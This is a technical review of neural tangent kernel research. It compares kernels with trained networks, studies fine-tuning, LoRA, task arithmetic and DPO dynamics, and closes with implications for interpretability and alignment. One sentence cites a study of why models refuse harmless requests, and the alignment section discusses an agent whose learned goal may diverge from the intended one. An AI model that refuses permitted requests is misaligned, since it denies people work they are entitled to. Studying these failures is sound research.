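The best kernel, with 11 layers and pooling, reaches 77.43%, only 5.5 points below its network. Without pooling, the kernels win at up to six layers, but the networks keep improving with depth and the kernels do not. (The three-layer network without pooling never fitted its training set completely, so part of its deficit is underfitting.)

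Weight sharing may explain some of the difference in the deeper networks. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so when an object moves across the image, its pattern of activations moves too. At infinite width, this sharing has no effect on the kernel unless the network also pools. Lee and colleagues tested the effect at finite width by shifting the test images. Without pooling, a wide convolutional network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected network, while a narrow convolutional network trained with weight decay lost it much more slowly.

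Approximating the kernel with a finite network can underestimate the kernel's accuracy. Arora and colleagues built approximate kernels from the gradients of random networks with 128 channels. On the easy task of telling aeroplanes from cars, these could be about 5 percentage points less accurate than the exact kernel.

Exact kernels take a lot of compute, though. With pooling, the calculation compares each of the 1,024 positions in one image with each position in the other, which makes about a million comparisons per pair of images. Lee and colleagues put the total for all of CIFAR-10 at around 1,200 GPU hours.

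They also raised the pooled NTK's accuracy to 83.2% by partially whitening the images. Adding flipped and shifted copies of the images would have made the kernel matrix too large, so they solved separate kernel machines on batches of altered images and averaged the predictions. The averaged predictions were 83.7% accurate for the NTK and 84.8% accurate for the kernel of the same network with its hidden layers frozen.

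The frozen-layer kernel also usually matched or beat the NTK on CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing images). So training the hidden layers in the kernel regime brought little or no benefit on these image tasks.

In 2020, Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues reached 89.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a kernel modelled on a convolutional network, but they tuned it on the test set and no finite network corresponds to it. In 2023, Ben Adlam and colleagues used many GPUs to solve kernel regressions with up to five million examples. They reached 91.2% on CIFAR-10 after expanding the training set 20-fold with altered copies of its images.

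A pure kernel method had thus surpassed the accuracy of the widened networks from Chizat's experiment, although it used far more data augmentation and computation. Networks had also improved, and in 2024 Keller Jordan trained a convolutional network to 94% accuracy in 3.29 seconds on a single GPU.

### Where kernels match or beat networks

In Lee and colleagues' experiments, infinitely wide fully connected networks outperformed finite ones with three layers of 2,048 neurons, even when the finite networks used a large learning rate, weight decay or early stopping. The finite networks matched them only when the researchers averaged the predictions of several networks with different random initialisations.

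This suggests that the finite networks did worse than the kernels mainly because of randomness in their initial weights, which kernel regression averages out. For convolutional networks with pooling, however, the averaged networks clearly outperformed the best kernels.

In 2022, Leonardo Petrini and colleagues found that feature learning helps modern convolutional architectures classify images but hurts fully connected networks on the same images. They explained that a network that learns features tends to rely on a few neurons, which makes its output vary too sharply in directions where the true function is smooth. A fixed kernel spreads the function over many neurons, so its output is smoother.

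*Neural Tangents* (Novak, Xiao and colleagues, 2019), which presents a software library for computing these kernels, also reports that infinitely wide networks compete best with finite ones when they are fully or locally connected. A locally connected layer is like a convolutional one but has separate weights at each position. The best fully connected kernel in Lee and colleagues' comparison reached 62.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is low for image classification.

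Kernels have a more useful advantage on small datasets. *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks* (Kim, Lozano and Yang, 2020) cites results from Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, who tested the NTK on 90 small datasets, mostly tables of numbers and categories. An SVM with the NTK averaged 82.0% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for random forests, which average many decision trees, and about 81% for the corresponding networks. On CIFAR-10 with between 10 and 640 training images, the convolutional NTK beat ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network, by 1 to 3 points.

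In 2025, Noah Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a transformer pre-trained on artificial tables, outperformed earlier methods on tabular datasets with up to 10,000 rows. TabPFN uses what it learned from other tables, so its success does not overturn the results of comparing networks trained from scratch with their kernels.

### Does more width or more data close the gap?

A comparison at one training-set size can mislead, because the ranking may change as data are added. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, therefore measured how fast test error falls with the number of examples n. They assumed a power law,

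test error ≈ c·n^(−β),

where a larger exponent β means that the learner makes better use of additional data. The task was to tell dogs from horses in a large collection of artificial images resembling CIFAR-10.

Three models were trained with the same loss, optimiser and learning rate: a convolutional network with 64 channels in its first layer, the kernel machine built from that network's initial tangent kernel, and the infinite-width NTK. Because the network also used NTK scaling, the three models' results would have to agree at infinite width.

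| Model | Exponent β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.307 | 9.6 times as much |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| Initial tangent kernel | 0.185 | 42 times as much |

If these trends continued, the network's advantage would grow without limit with more data. The exponents come from two-class problems and a limited range of sample sizes, so they may not hold elsewhere. The network's exponent was fairly robust to changes in training. It was 0.333 with triple the learning rate, 0.262 with a tenth of the learning rate, 0.310 without momentum, and 0.294 with full-batch gradient descent.

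The exponent changed little with width over the range that Vyas and colleagues were able to test in this way, from 0.276 with 16 channels to 0.279 with 1,024. With n fixed at 4,000, the network's test error fell at first as the width grew, but then rose towards that of the infinite-width NTK. The rise was clearer in a second task, which was to tell odd house numbers from even ones after training on 1,000 images, with widths up to 4,096. Under NTK scaling, the gap between the network and the kernel therefore closes at large width because the network's error rises.

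Lee and colleagues found that accuracy improved steadily with width for most architectures. The exception was an unpooled convolutional network under NTK scaling, which was most accurate at an intermediate width. The two studies are compatible. If a pooled network is more accurate than its kernel, its accuracy must eventually fall towards the kernel's as width grows, but this may happen only at widths nobody has tried. Under μP, a network need not approach a fixed kernel as it gets wider.

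Vyas and colleagues point out that practical networks usually have far more training examples than neurons per layer, the opposite of what the kernel regime requires. They also tested higher-order corrections of the kind Huang and Yau's hierarchy describes, and found that corrections calculated at initialisation did not reproduce the trained network's performance.

### How the kernel changes during training

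Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, followed the tangent kernel of ResNet-20, a small residual network, through 200 epochs (passes through the training set) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared the kernel matrices **Θ** and **Θ**′ at two times by

1 − ⟨**Θ**, **Θ**′⟩/(‖**Θ**‖_F‖**Θ**′‖_F),

where the inner product multiplies matching entries and adds them up. This distance is zero if the kernel has changed only in size. The kernel changed rapidly for the first two or three epochs and then more slowly, at a steady rate. The same pattern appeared when they held the learning rate constant, so scheduled cuts in the learning rate did not cause the slowdown.

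To find out when the kernel becomes useful, they trained the network normally up to some epoch, then replaced it with its linear expansion around the current weights and trained that instead. Switching after three or four epochs reduced the error to less than about a third of that of a network linearised at the start. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs, or 15% to 45% of the full training time, gave about the same error as training normally to the end.

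A large learning rate explains only part of the difference. Fort and colleagues also continued the nonlinear training from each epoch with a very small learning rate. This still beat linearised training if the switch came in the first few epochs, but not later. In this early phase, the random choice of training batches also affects where the network ends up. If two copies of a network start receiving different batches in the first epochs, they usually reach solutions with a barrier of high error on the straight line between them. The barrier nearly disappears if the copies train identically for the first two to five epochs.

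Vyas and colleagues dispute the idea that the tangent kernel changes quickly early in training and slowly afterwards. They extracted the kernel at many points during training, fitted each one to the full training set of 64,000 images, and plotted its test error against training time on log-log axes. For the first 140 batches, about half an epoch, the kernel's performance hardly changed and the network behaved like its linearised model. After that, the kernel's error fell along a roughly straight line until the experiment ended after 32 epochs.

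A straight line on such a plot means that each doubling of training time reduces the error by the same fraction. If the error falls as t^(−0.3), for example, it drops by 19% between epochs 1 and 2 and by another 19% between epochs 16 and 32. On ordinary axes this looks like a burst of learning followed by a long slow phase, so some of the disagreement is about how to plot the same behaviour. The two groups also measured different quantities, the kernel's rotation and the accuracy of its predictions. The rotation can slow while the prediction error keeps falling by a constant factor per doubling.

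Both studies found that the kernel keeps changing long after the first epochs. Training the network on more data also keeps improving the kernel. Vyas and colleagues took kernels from networks trained on 16,000 and 64,000 images, then measured how each kernel's test error fell as it was fitted to more data. The second kernel was more accurate, but the scaling exponents were 0.103 and 0.097, compared with 0.307 for the network. A kernel learned from a fixed number of examples therefore cannot reproduce the network's improvement with data.

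### Is the optimiser to blame?

Yang and Hu's theorem implies that hidden features stay fixed in the kernel regime, and many researchers think this is why kernels do worse than real networks. In *Infinite Width Models That Work*, Sernau (2024) disputes this and attributes at least part of the gap to weak optimisers.

The theoretical argument starts from an infinitely wide layer whose neurons have weights ω with density ρ(ω). If g(x; ω) is the output of a neuron and M(ω) its output weight, the network computes

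f(x) = ∫ ρ(ω) g(x; ω) M(ω) dω.

Suppose feature learning moves the neurons and changes their density from ρ to ρ′. If ρ is positive everywhere, we can get the same function by leaving the neurons where they are and multiplying the output weight of each neuron ω by ρ′(ω)/ρ(ω). An infinite frozen layer already contains every possible neuron, so we only have to choose output weights that select the useful ones.

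This shows that a suitable set of output weights exists, but gradient descent on those weights may not find it. Sernau argues that whenever moving the neurons would lower the training loss, adjusting the output weights can lower it too. However, many settings of the output weights fit the training data equally well but give different predictions on new inputs. Gradient descent on output weights that start at zero tends to find a solution with a small norm, while selecting a few rare neurons may require enormous weights.

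Sernau trained a six-layer transformer on C4, a large collection of web text, for 40,000 steps. Some versions of the model kept the normal blocks of neurons between the attention layers, others froze the first layer of each block, and others replaced the blocks with a kernel model of the same width. The kernel model trained with ordinary gradient steps had a higher loss than the frozen network. Neither could learn features in these blocks, so feature learning cannot explain that part of the gap.

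Sernau then derived a kernel version of Adam. Instead of adapting the step size for each weight separately, it shares the adjustment across all the features, which keeps the infinite-width limit computable. With batches of one example and output weights that start at zero, the predictor after t steps is

f(x) = −η Σᵢ cᵢℓ′ᵢK(x, xᵢ),

where i runs over the steps, ℓ′ᵢ is the derivative of the loss at step i, and cᵢ is a factor that depends on the gradients but not on x. In the experiment, this version closely matched the frozen network across a wide range of widths. Sernau left it to future work to test whether it can also match the normal network at very large width.

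The new optimiser changes the coefficients but not the kernel, so it is still subject to the limits on what a fixed kernel can learn from n examples, which hold for any coefficients. A weak optimiser also cannot explain the 5.5-point gap that Arora and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, because they solved the kernel regression exactly and used plain stochastic gradient descent only for the network.

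Sernau's result is more relevant to experiments in which gradient descent trains the kernel model but does not converge. Chizat's linearised networks are an extreme case, and a better optimiser might have raised their accuracy considerably. Sernau's experiment also used the kernel for a frozen hidden layer, which omits the NTK's contribution from the hidden weights. This difference may not matter much, because frozen-layer kernels did well in Lee and colleagues' comparison.

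An exact kernel comparison would be far harder for a large language model than for CIFAR-10. A kernel matrix for a billion training tokens (words or pieces of words) would have 10¹⁸ entries and take up 8 million terabytes in double precision. The evidence from language models is therefore mostly indirect. For example, Dey and colleagues' experiments with lazy transformer blocks compared networks with each other, not with a fixed kernel.

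### Does more feature learning mean better predictions?

Even if learned features explain why networks beat kernels, how much a kernel changes may be a poor guide to how well the network predicts. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) separates the strength of feature learning from the quality of the features. It measures quality by how much lower the network's test error is than that of its NTK. Its measures of strength include one minus the alignment between the initial and final tangent kernels.

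On staircase functions, fully connected networks had test errors orders of magnitude below those of their NTKs once the training set had more than about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, a wide residual network and its NTK improved at similar rates up to about 10,000 training examples.

Göring and colleagues then trained networks on the true labels and on randomly shuffled ones. A useful measure of quality should distinguish the two, since nothing can predict shuffled labels on new inputs. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the change in the kernel did not distinguish them. On staircase functions, the kernel changed more with true labels once there were about 3,000 examples, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed this difference while hardly changing the test error.

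A measure based on the last hidden layer also failed, because it did not separate true from shuffled labels on either task. It is the number of the layer's main features needed to account for 95% of the network's output, so a low number indicates strong feature learning.

These results show that we cannot infer good predictions from a large kernel change, because a network can also change its features to memorise noise. But they do not show that feature learning is unnecessary, since the networks trained on staircase functions predicted far better than their initial kernels could. Their features must have changed in a useful way, although the measures of strength could not distinguish that change from a useless one.

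Comparing true with shuffled labels also does not show whether stronger feature learning helps with real labels. In 2024, Alexander Atanasov and colleagues varied the output scale across many models and datasets, using each training example only once and retuning the learning rate for each scale. They often found the best performance far into the feature-learning regime. The fully connected image classifiers that Petrini and colleagues studied are an exception.

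Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, examine the trained tangent features themselves instead of their distance from the initial ones. Near a solution where the network's curvature is negligible, their measure is the effective dimension

D = Σⱼ (μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ))²,

where λ is the strength of the weight decay and the μⱼ are the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel matrix after training, divided by n. Each eigenvalue much larger than λ adds about 1 to D, and each much smaller one adds almost nothing.

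Kharel and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the noise and the choice of solution, the expected gap between training and test loss is at most of order √(D/n), where D is the kernel's effective dimension and n is the number of training examples. Suppose λ = 0.01 and a kernel has 1,000 equal eigenvalues that sum to 10.99. Its effective dimension is about 274. If training changes the eigenvalues to ten of 1 and 990 of 0.001, their sum stays the same, but the effective dimension falls to about 18 and the bound falls to about a quarter of its earlier value.

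In experiments on artificial data and standard regression datasets, training compressed the tangent features, and the bound agreed with the observed gaps. The test loss in the theorem uses new noisy labels at the training inputs, so it does not measure how well a network predicts at new inputs.

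## Does fine-tuning a pre-trained model stay in the kernel regime?

Fine-tuning further trains a network that has already learned from a large dataset, usually on far fewer examples of a single task. In current practice, kernel behaviour is most likely to appear during fine-tuning, because a pre-trained network may need to change only a little.

Under Chizat and colleagues' criterion, width makes training lazier by reducing the network's curvature, and pre-training does so by bringing its outputs closer to the labels. The same pre-trained network can still be lazy on one task and not on another. Take the two-weight network f(x) = abx, with a = b = 1 after pre-training. If the new target at x = 1 is 1.1, gradient flow raises the tangent kernel a² + b² from 2 to 2.2. The linearised model fits this target at a = b = 1.05, where the real network outputs 1.1025, which is close to the target. If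 the new target is 4, the kernel quadruples, and the real network outputs 6.25 at the linearised model's solution.

For fine-tuning, the relevant kernel is the tangent kernel at the pre-trained weights θ₀. It is fixed before the network sees the fine-tuning data, but unlike the NTK at random initialisation, it depends on the pre-training data and already contains learned features. The lower bounds for rotation-invariant kernels therefore do not apply to it. The linearised model also starts from the pre-trained network's useful predictions instead of a random function, and adds a correction to them. In 2022, Alexander Wei and colleagues found that regression with such kernels came within 6 percentage points of fine-tuning on several image tasks.

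### Fourteen language tasks

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested whether fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime using RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, trained to fill in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class. In most experiments they turned the task into a missing-word problem. For a film review, for example, they appended "It was" and a blank, then compared the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

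The table compares the test accuracy of stochastic gradient descent and kernel regression on seven of the tasks, averaged over five random training sets.

| Task | Fine-tuned, 16 per class | Kernel, 16 per class | Fine-tuned, 64 per class | Kernel, 64 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment (SST-2) | 89.0% | 88.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 88.5% | 88.6% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
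| News topic (AG News) | 84.2% | 82.1% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| Question and answer match (QNLI) | 62.1% | 60.1% | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| Entailment (MNLI) | 59.2% | 53.0% | 68.7% | 60.4% |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 65.7% | 57.8% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Question type (TREC) | 80.3% | 56.0% | 93.2% | 77.8% |

On the three tasks about relations between sentences, the kernel fell further behind as the training set grew. On TREC it caught up somewhat, but was still 15 points behind.

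A kernel can predict well even if training does not follow it, so Malladi and colleagues also tested the training itself. They required that the linearised model, given the fine-tuned weights, recover at least half of fine-tuning's improvement over the pre-trained model, and that the average relative change in the kernel's entries stay below 2. The kernel solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those showed kernel behaviour by these criteria. The criteria are generous, since a typical kernel entry could nearly triple and still count as fixed.

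The kernel solved the AG News task, but fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser did not behave like the linearised model. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have kept training in the kernel regime, but they used a larger one because it gave the best accuracy in their search.

How closely the kernel matches fine-tuning also depends on the prompt. Fine-tuning without a prompt usually means attaching a new output layer and training the whole network. The kernel trailed this method by as much as 16 points on tasks where it came within 3 points of prompted fine-tuning. Malladi and colleagues explain this with a theorem about very wide pre-trained networks. If the prompt makes the task so similar to pre-training that the initial error goes to zero as width grows, fine-tuning becomes linear in the weights and the gradients stay fixed. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM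 Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) also proves that the kernel remains stable when training starts from pre-trained weights, for sufficiently wide networks, including transformer decoders.

Some of the failures fit this explanation, such as TREC, where the prompt was just a colon and gave the model little information about what to predict. But the pre-trained model was much better than chance on the entailment tasks MNLI and SNLI, where the kernel failed, and close to chance on QNLI and RTE (also an entailment task), where the kernel often succeeded. Good accuracy before fine-tuning is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the kernel to work.

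### Low-rank adaptation

Developers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA freezes a weight matrix W and trains a correction BA, where B has r columns and A has r rows. A 768 by 768 matrix in RoBERTa-base has 589,824 weights, but LoRA with r = 8 trains only 12,288 for it.

Training starts with B at zero and A random. If G is the gradient with respect to W, the gradient with respect to A is BᵀG, which is initially zero, and the gradient with respect to B is GAᵀ. The initial LoRA features are therefore a random projection of the full fine-tuning features. Random projections roughly preserve inner products if r is large enough, so Malladi and colleagues conclude that LoRA has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. They treat A as a fixed set of random features.

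Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, allow both factors to train. They assume that the network is linear in the correction BA. The loss is then convex in BA but not in B and A separately, as in the two-weight example. With n training examples and K outputs, they prove that there are no spurious local minima if

r(r + 1)/2 > Kn.

The proof stacks B and Aᵀ into one matrix Q with r columns. If these columns are linearly dependent, the factors have a spare direction in which training can grow, from zero, any rank-one correction that would reduce the loss. At a local minimum no such correction exists, so the minimum is global. The proof must then rule out local minima with independent columns. At such a point, a symmetric matrix built from the loss gradients must map all r columns to zero, which imposes at least r(r + 1)/2 conditions. The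 training outputs provide only Kn degrees of freedom to meet them. If the conditions outnumber the degrees of freedom, an arbitrarily small random perturbation of the loss almost surely makes them impossible to satisfy.

Strictly, the theorem covers only the perturbed loss, which developers do not use. With two outputs and 32 training examples, it requires a rank of at least 11, and the common rank of 8 covers at most 17 examples. For 60,000 examples the required rank is 490, which gives the correction more weights than the matrix it corrects. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly for very small training sets, although larger ones may not need such a high rank in practice.

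Jang and colleagues trained linearised RoBERTa models on six tasks with 32 examples each. The models reached the same training loss at every rank tested, but took longer at lower ranks. Plateaus and saddle points, which can exist even without bad minima, may explain the delay.

These experiments assume linearity, so they don't test whether ordinary LoRA training stays linear. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) tried to keep training linear by penalising distance from the pre-trained weights with the term ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖². The table shows their results for RoBERTa-base on SST-2. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities.

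| Penalty λ | Distance moved | Divergence from linearised model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.519 | 0.540 | 91.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.560 | 93.0% |
| 10 | 0.336 | 0.433 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.292 | 0.320 | 89.3% |

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that the penalty brings the two models closer together with little loss of accuracy. That holds for λ = 10, but in the second row the weights moved 72% less than in the first and the divergence did not fall. Their theoretical bound on the gap between the models also grows with training time, even with a strong penalty, so it guarantees little for long runs.

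### Adding and subtracting tasks

A task vector τ is the fine-tuned weights minus the pre-trained ones. In 2022, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues showed that adding several task vectors to a pre-trained model can teach it several tasks, while subtracting one can make it forget a task. Researchers suspected that this task arithmetic works because fine-tuning is linear. In a linearised model, changes in the output add up exactly:

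f(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), τ₁⟩ + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), τ₂⟩.

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023), Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard tested this explanation on eight image classification tasks using CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The table gives average accuracies for the smallest model they tested. When subtracting a task vector, they kept at least 95% of the model's original accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so a lower figure in the last column means more successful forgetting.

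| Model | All eight vectors added | Accuracy on a subtracted task |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 48.4% | 48.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4% | 24.0% |
| Ordinary task vectors in the linearised model | 57.1% | 14.8% |
| Task vectors from training the linearised model | 76.5% | 10.9% |

The linearised model does best on both tests when researchers train it directly. Its advantage in addition was smaller for the largest CLIP model, at 3.4 points instead of 5.1. But the third row shows that ordinary fine-tuning was not in the linear regime. Putting its task vectors into the linearised model lowered accuracy after addition by 14 points, and the change would have been small if fine-tuning had been linear. Task arithmetic still works in the ordinary model, so it does not require linearity.

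Linearity is not enough to prevent interference between tasks either. Adding the second task's vector, τ₂, leaves the linearised model's outputs on the first task nearly unchanged only if ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), τ₂⟩ is close to zero on that task's inputs. In kernel terms, the second task's training examples must have little combined influence on the outputs for those inputs. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call the general property weight disentanglement and find that pre-training produces it. When they started from random weights, linearised models reached 27.8% accuracy on single tasks but only 3.8% after the task vectors were added together, which is no better than an untrained network.

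### One step at a time

A tangent kernel can help to explain fine-tuning even if it changes, because a version of the exact equation for the outputs describes a single small step of gradient descent. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, write it for a model that chooses among V outputs. Let z(x) be the list of V scores, or logits, that the softmax turns into probabilities π(x). After one step of size η on example i,

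Δ log π(x) = −η A(x) Θₜ(x, xᵢ) gᵢ + an error of order η².

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. For cross-entropy it is π(xᵢ) − yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the correct output and 0 elsewhere. Θₜ is the V by V tangent kernel of the logits at the current weights, and determines how training on xᵢ changes the logits at x. The matrix A(x) = I − 1π(x)ᵀ, where 1 is a column of ones, converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. For a language model, the formula sums the contributions of all tokens in the training response, and the kernel depends on the responses as well as the prompts.

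Ren and Sutherland use the formula to study direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Long DPO runs often make both responses less likely. Suppose four possible responses have probabilities of 80%, 15%, 4% and 1%, and a training step pushes down the last one. If Θₜ is the identity and η = 1, the logits change by 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and −0.99. The new probabilities are about 89%, 8.7%, 2.1% and 0.2%. The most likely response gains 9 points. Less than 1 of those points comes from the rejected response, and the rest come from the second and third responses, which each lose about half their probability. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. DPO also pushes the preferred response up, but if that response was unlikely to begin with, the squeezing effect can still make it less likely overall.

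The effect comes from the softmax, so it doesn't depend on the kernel staying constant. Predictions over many steps do require some stability in the kernel. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), Ren and Sutherland tested a weaker condition than a constant kernel, that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly the same. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) similarly reports that language models' kernels changed during fine-tuning but kept a stable directional structure. A change in the kernel's size alone affects only the speed of training, as with silent alignment.

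Other researchers have applied the one-step formula to particular faults. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in vision-language models to rejected responses that already have a low probability under the model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the formula to study why models refuse harmless requests, but simplifies the problem by considering only the first token of the response. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) argues that analyses of individual updates don't show how a model's behaviour changes over a whole run, and tracks the probabilities of the most likely tokens directly.

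### Reinforcement learning on larger models

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, measured the KL divergence of six published language models from their linear expansions around the starting weights. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion weights. Four had been trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct, and two by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given responses. The divergence was between 0.04 and 0.13 for the reinforcement-learning models, but 12.7 and 17.9 for the supervised ones. In a separate test on a 3-billion-weight model, the tangent kernel also changed much less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning.

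In one pair of models, both trained from Qwen3-8B-Base, the divergence was 0.042 for reinforcement learning and 17.9 for supervised fine-tuning. The starting weights therefore do not explain the difference, but the data and the amount of training might. A small divergence is also weaker evidence of kernel behaviour if the model has barely changed, because any smooth model is close to its linear expansion after a short enough move. The share of unchanged weights is not enough to tell whether this explains the difference, since the supervised model in this pair left 69.5% of its weights unchanged, a larger share than two of the reinforcement-learning models did.

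Small changes in the weights can still alter a model's representations in a consistent way. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that reinforcement learning compresses representations and makes the model's responses less varied, while supervised fine-tuning and DPO expand the representations.

The linear approximation began to fail when Nguyen and colleagues extended a 3-billion-weight model's training on hard mathematics problems from 512 steps to 2,048. They scored the model by the share of test problems it solved at least once in 128 attempts. After 512 steps on hard problems, its score on a set of olympiad questions had risen from 68.8% to 69.9%, while the same amount of training on easy problems instead lowered it to 66.4%. During the longer training on hard problems, the model solved more and more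 of the problems that the original model could not, but it lost the ability to solve easier ones, and its overall score fell.

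## What does the answer change for interpretability and alignment?

Interpretability researchers study how a trained network produces its outputs, often by looking for concepts in its hidden layers. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Many arguments in both fields assume that training builds something inside the network, such as a dog detector, a planning algorithm or a goal. In the kernel regime the hidden representations stay as they were at random initialisation, so these arguments would need restating.

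### If large models were fixed-kernel machines

The hidden neurons of a fixed-kernel machine do not learn concepts. A neuron that responds to dogs could exist only if the random initial weights happened to produce one. In the discussion of his *Updating the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021), John Wentworth considers it plausible that random weights produce edge detectors but not dog detectors, because there are far too many possible circuits of that size for a network to contain most of them. If the random layer were wide enough, a researcher could still train a linear probe, a linear classifier on the hidden activations, to recognise dogs, but only the probe would have learned the concept.

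The training data, the kernel and the initial output would determine the trained function completely. Developers could then study its behaviour without looking at hidden layers, for instance by computing robustness certificates from the kernel. (Domingos's doubts about learned representations would also be justified for such models, though his formula does not show that real networks are among them.)

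Predicting behaviour would still matter, because training data can leave a goal ambiguous. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* (2022) gives the example of a game-playing agent trained to reach a coin that is always at the end of the level. If the coin is later moved, the agent may go to the coin or to the end of the level, and both behaviours fit the training data.

A fixed kernel resolves this kind of ambiguity before training starts. Suppose a model has two features, the coin's position c and the position l of the end of the level, with kernel cc′ + 9ll′. In the training data, c and l are always equal, and the target is their shared value. The interpolating solution with the smallest norm is 0.1c + 0.9l, so the prediction depends mostly on where the level ends. In a network that learns features, the relative weight of c and l can also depend on how the features change during training.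 The ambiguity exists in both regimes because it comes from the data.

### Can a kernel machine transfer what it has learned?

In 2021, contributors to the AI Alignment Forum debated whether the NTK can explain deep learning if the NTK's features never change. The argument that it can't was based on transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task learns a related task from fewer examples. In the kernel regime, training on the first task doesn't change the kernel, only the function from which training on the second task starts.

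Wentworth objected that the starting function could carry useful information, since many functions fit the new data. The reply was that this is the least transfer a learning algorithm could have. For example, learning one task that involves eyes would help with another only if the eyes affect the output in the same way in both.

The earlier formula for the trained output supports this reply. With f₁ as the initial output, kernel regression has to learn the difference between the new target and f₁. If the new target equals f₁, there is nothing to learn. If it is −f₁, the initial squared error is four times what it would be starting from zero. If the new target and f₁ are uncorrelated and equally large, the error is twice what it would be starting from zero. In both of these cases, previous training makes the second task harder. A network that had learned useful hidden features could fit −f₁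 by changing the signs of its output weights.

Wentworth also suspected that the theorems about individual neurons missed changes in combinations of activations, which interpretability researchers often study. Many tiny changes can add up in the right combination, as they do in the earlier example of a ReLU network with 10,000 neurons and two inputs at right angles. The vector of hidden activations on the first input has a length of about 71, and training moves it by about 0.84. Its component along the initial output weights changes by 0.59, which is similar in size to that component's initial value.

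However, almost every other direction changes very little. Wentworth suggested that principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, might pick out the directions that had changed. The debate left this open, but the infinite-width theorems imply that it would not do so in the limit. The positions of the inputs along the principal components depend only on the inner products between their activation vectors. In the limit, training doesn't change these inner products divided by the width, so the analysis would give the same positions before and after training.

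Wentworth also argued that kernels perform so much like networks that feature learning could hardly be essential. Defenders of feature learning answered that the match was closest on easy tasks. They cited measurements in which a network beat its tangent kernel by 0.5 percentage points on MNIST, 13 on CIFAR and 18 on a subset of ImageNet. Wentworth found this moderately persuasive, and the later experiments on scaling with data also support their answer.

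In an apparent case of transfer with a tangent kernel, also raised in the debate, Wesley Maddox and colleagues first trained a network normally and then used its tangent kernel for new tasks. The kernel therefore already contained learned features, as in the studies of fine-tuning.

Another participant proposed that learned features only allow networks to be smaller and don't improve generalisation. ResNet-18 takes about 200,000 input numbers per ImageNet picture, and its layers are at least a hundred times narrower, so random features might not be expressive enough, though they could work in a much wider network. This may be part of the explanation, but the lower bounds for fixed kernels hold even at infinite width, where expressiveness is not the constraint.

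### Is the kernel a simplicity prior?

If training favoured simple functions, researchers might predict which of several possible goals a network would learn. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* makes this idea precise by treating the NTK as the covariance of a Gaussian process. Before any data are seen, the log-probability density of a list of labels y is, up to a constant,

−½ yᵀ**Θ**⁻¹y = −½ Σᵢ ⟨vᵢ, y⟩²/λᵢ,

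where the vᵢ are the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix, with length 1, and the λᵢ are its eigenvalues. Labels are more probable if they line up with eigenvectors that have large eigenvalues. For two inputs at right angles, the labels (1, 1) have about 1.4 times the density of (1, −1).

This definition of simplicity is usable but hard to connect to alignment. For inputs spread evenly over an interval, most of the eigenvectors are sine waves. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* points out that we do not know how to express a concept such as deception using sine waves, and concludes that the theory so far tells us "not too much" about alignment.

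The forum debate raised a further problem, which is that "simplicity prior" can mean two things:

- Probable functions are simple. A randomly initialised network is unlikely to compute any particular complicated function.
- Simple functions are probable. Every function with a short description has a reasonably high probability.

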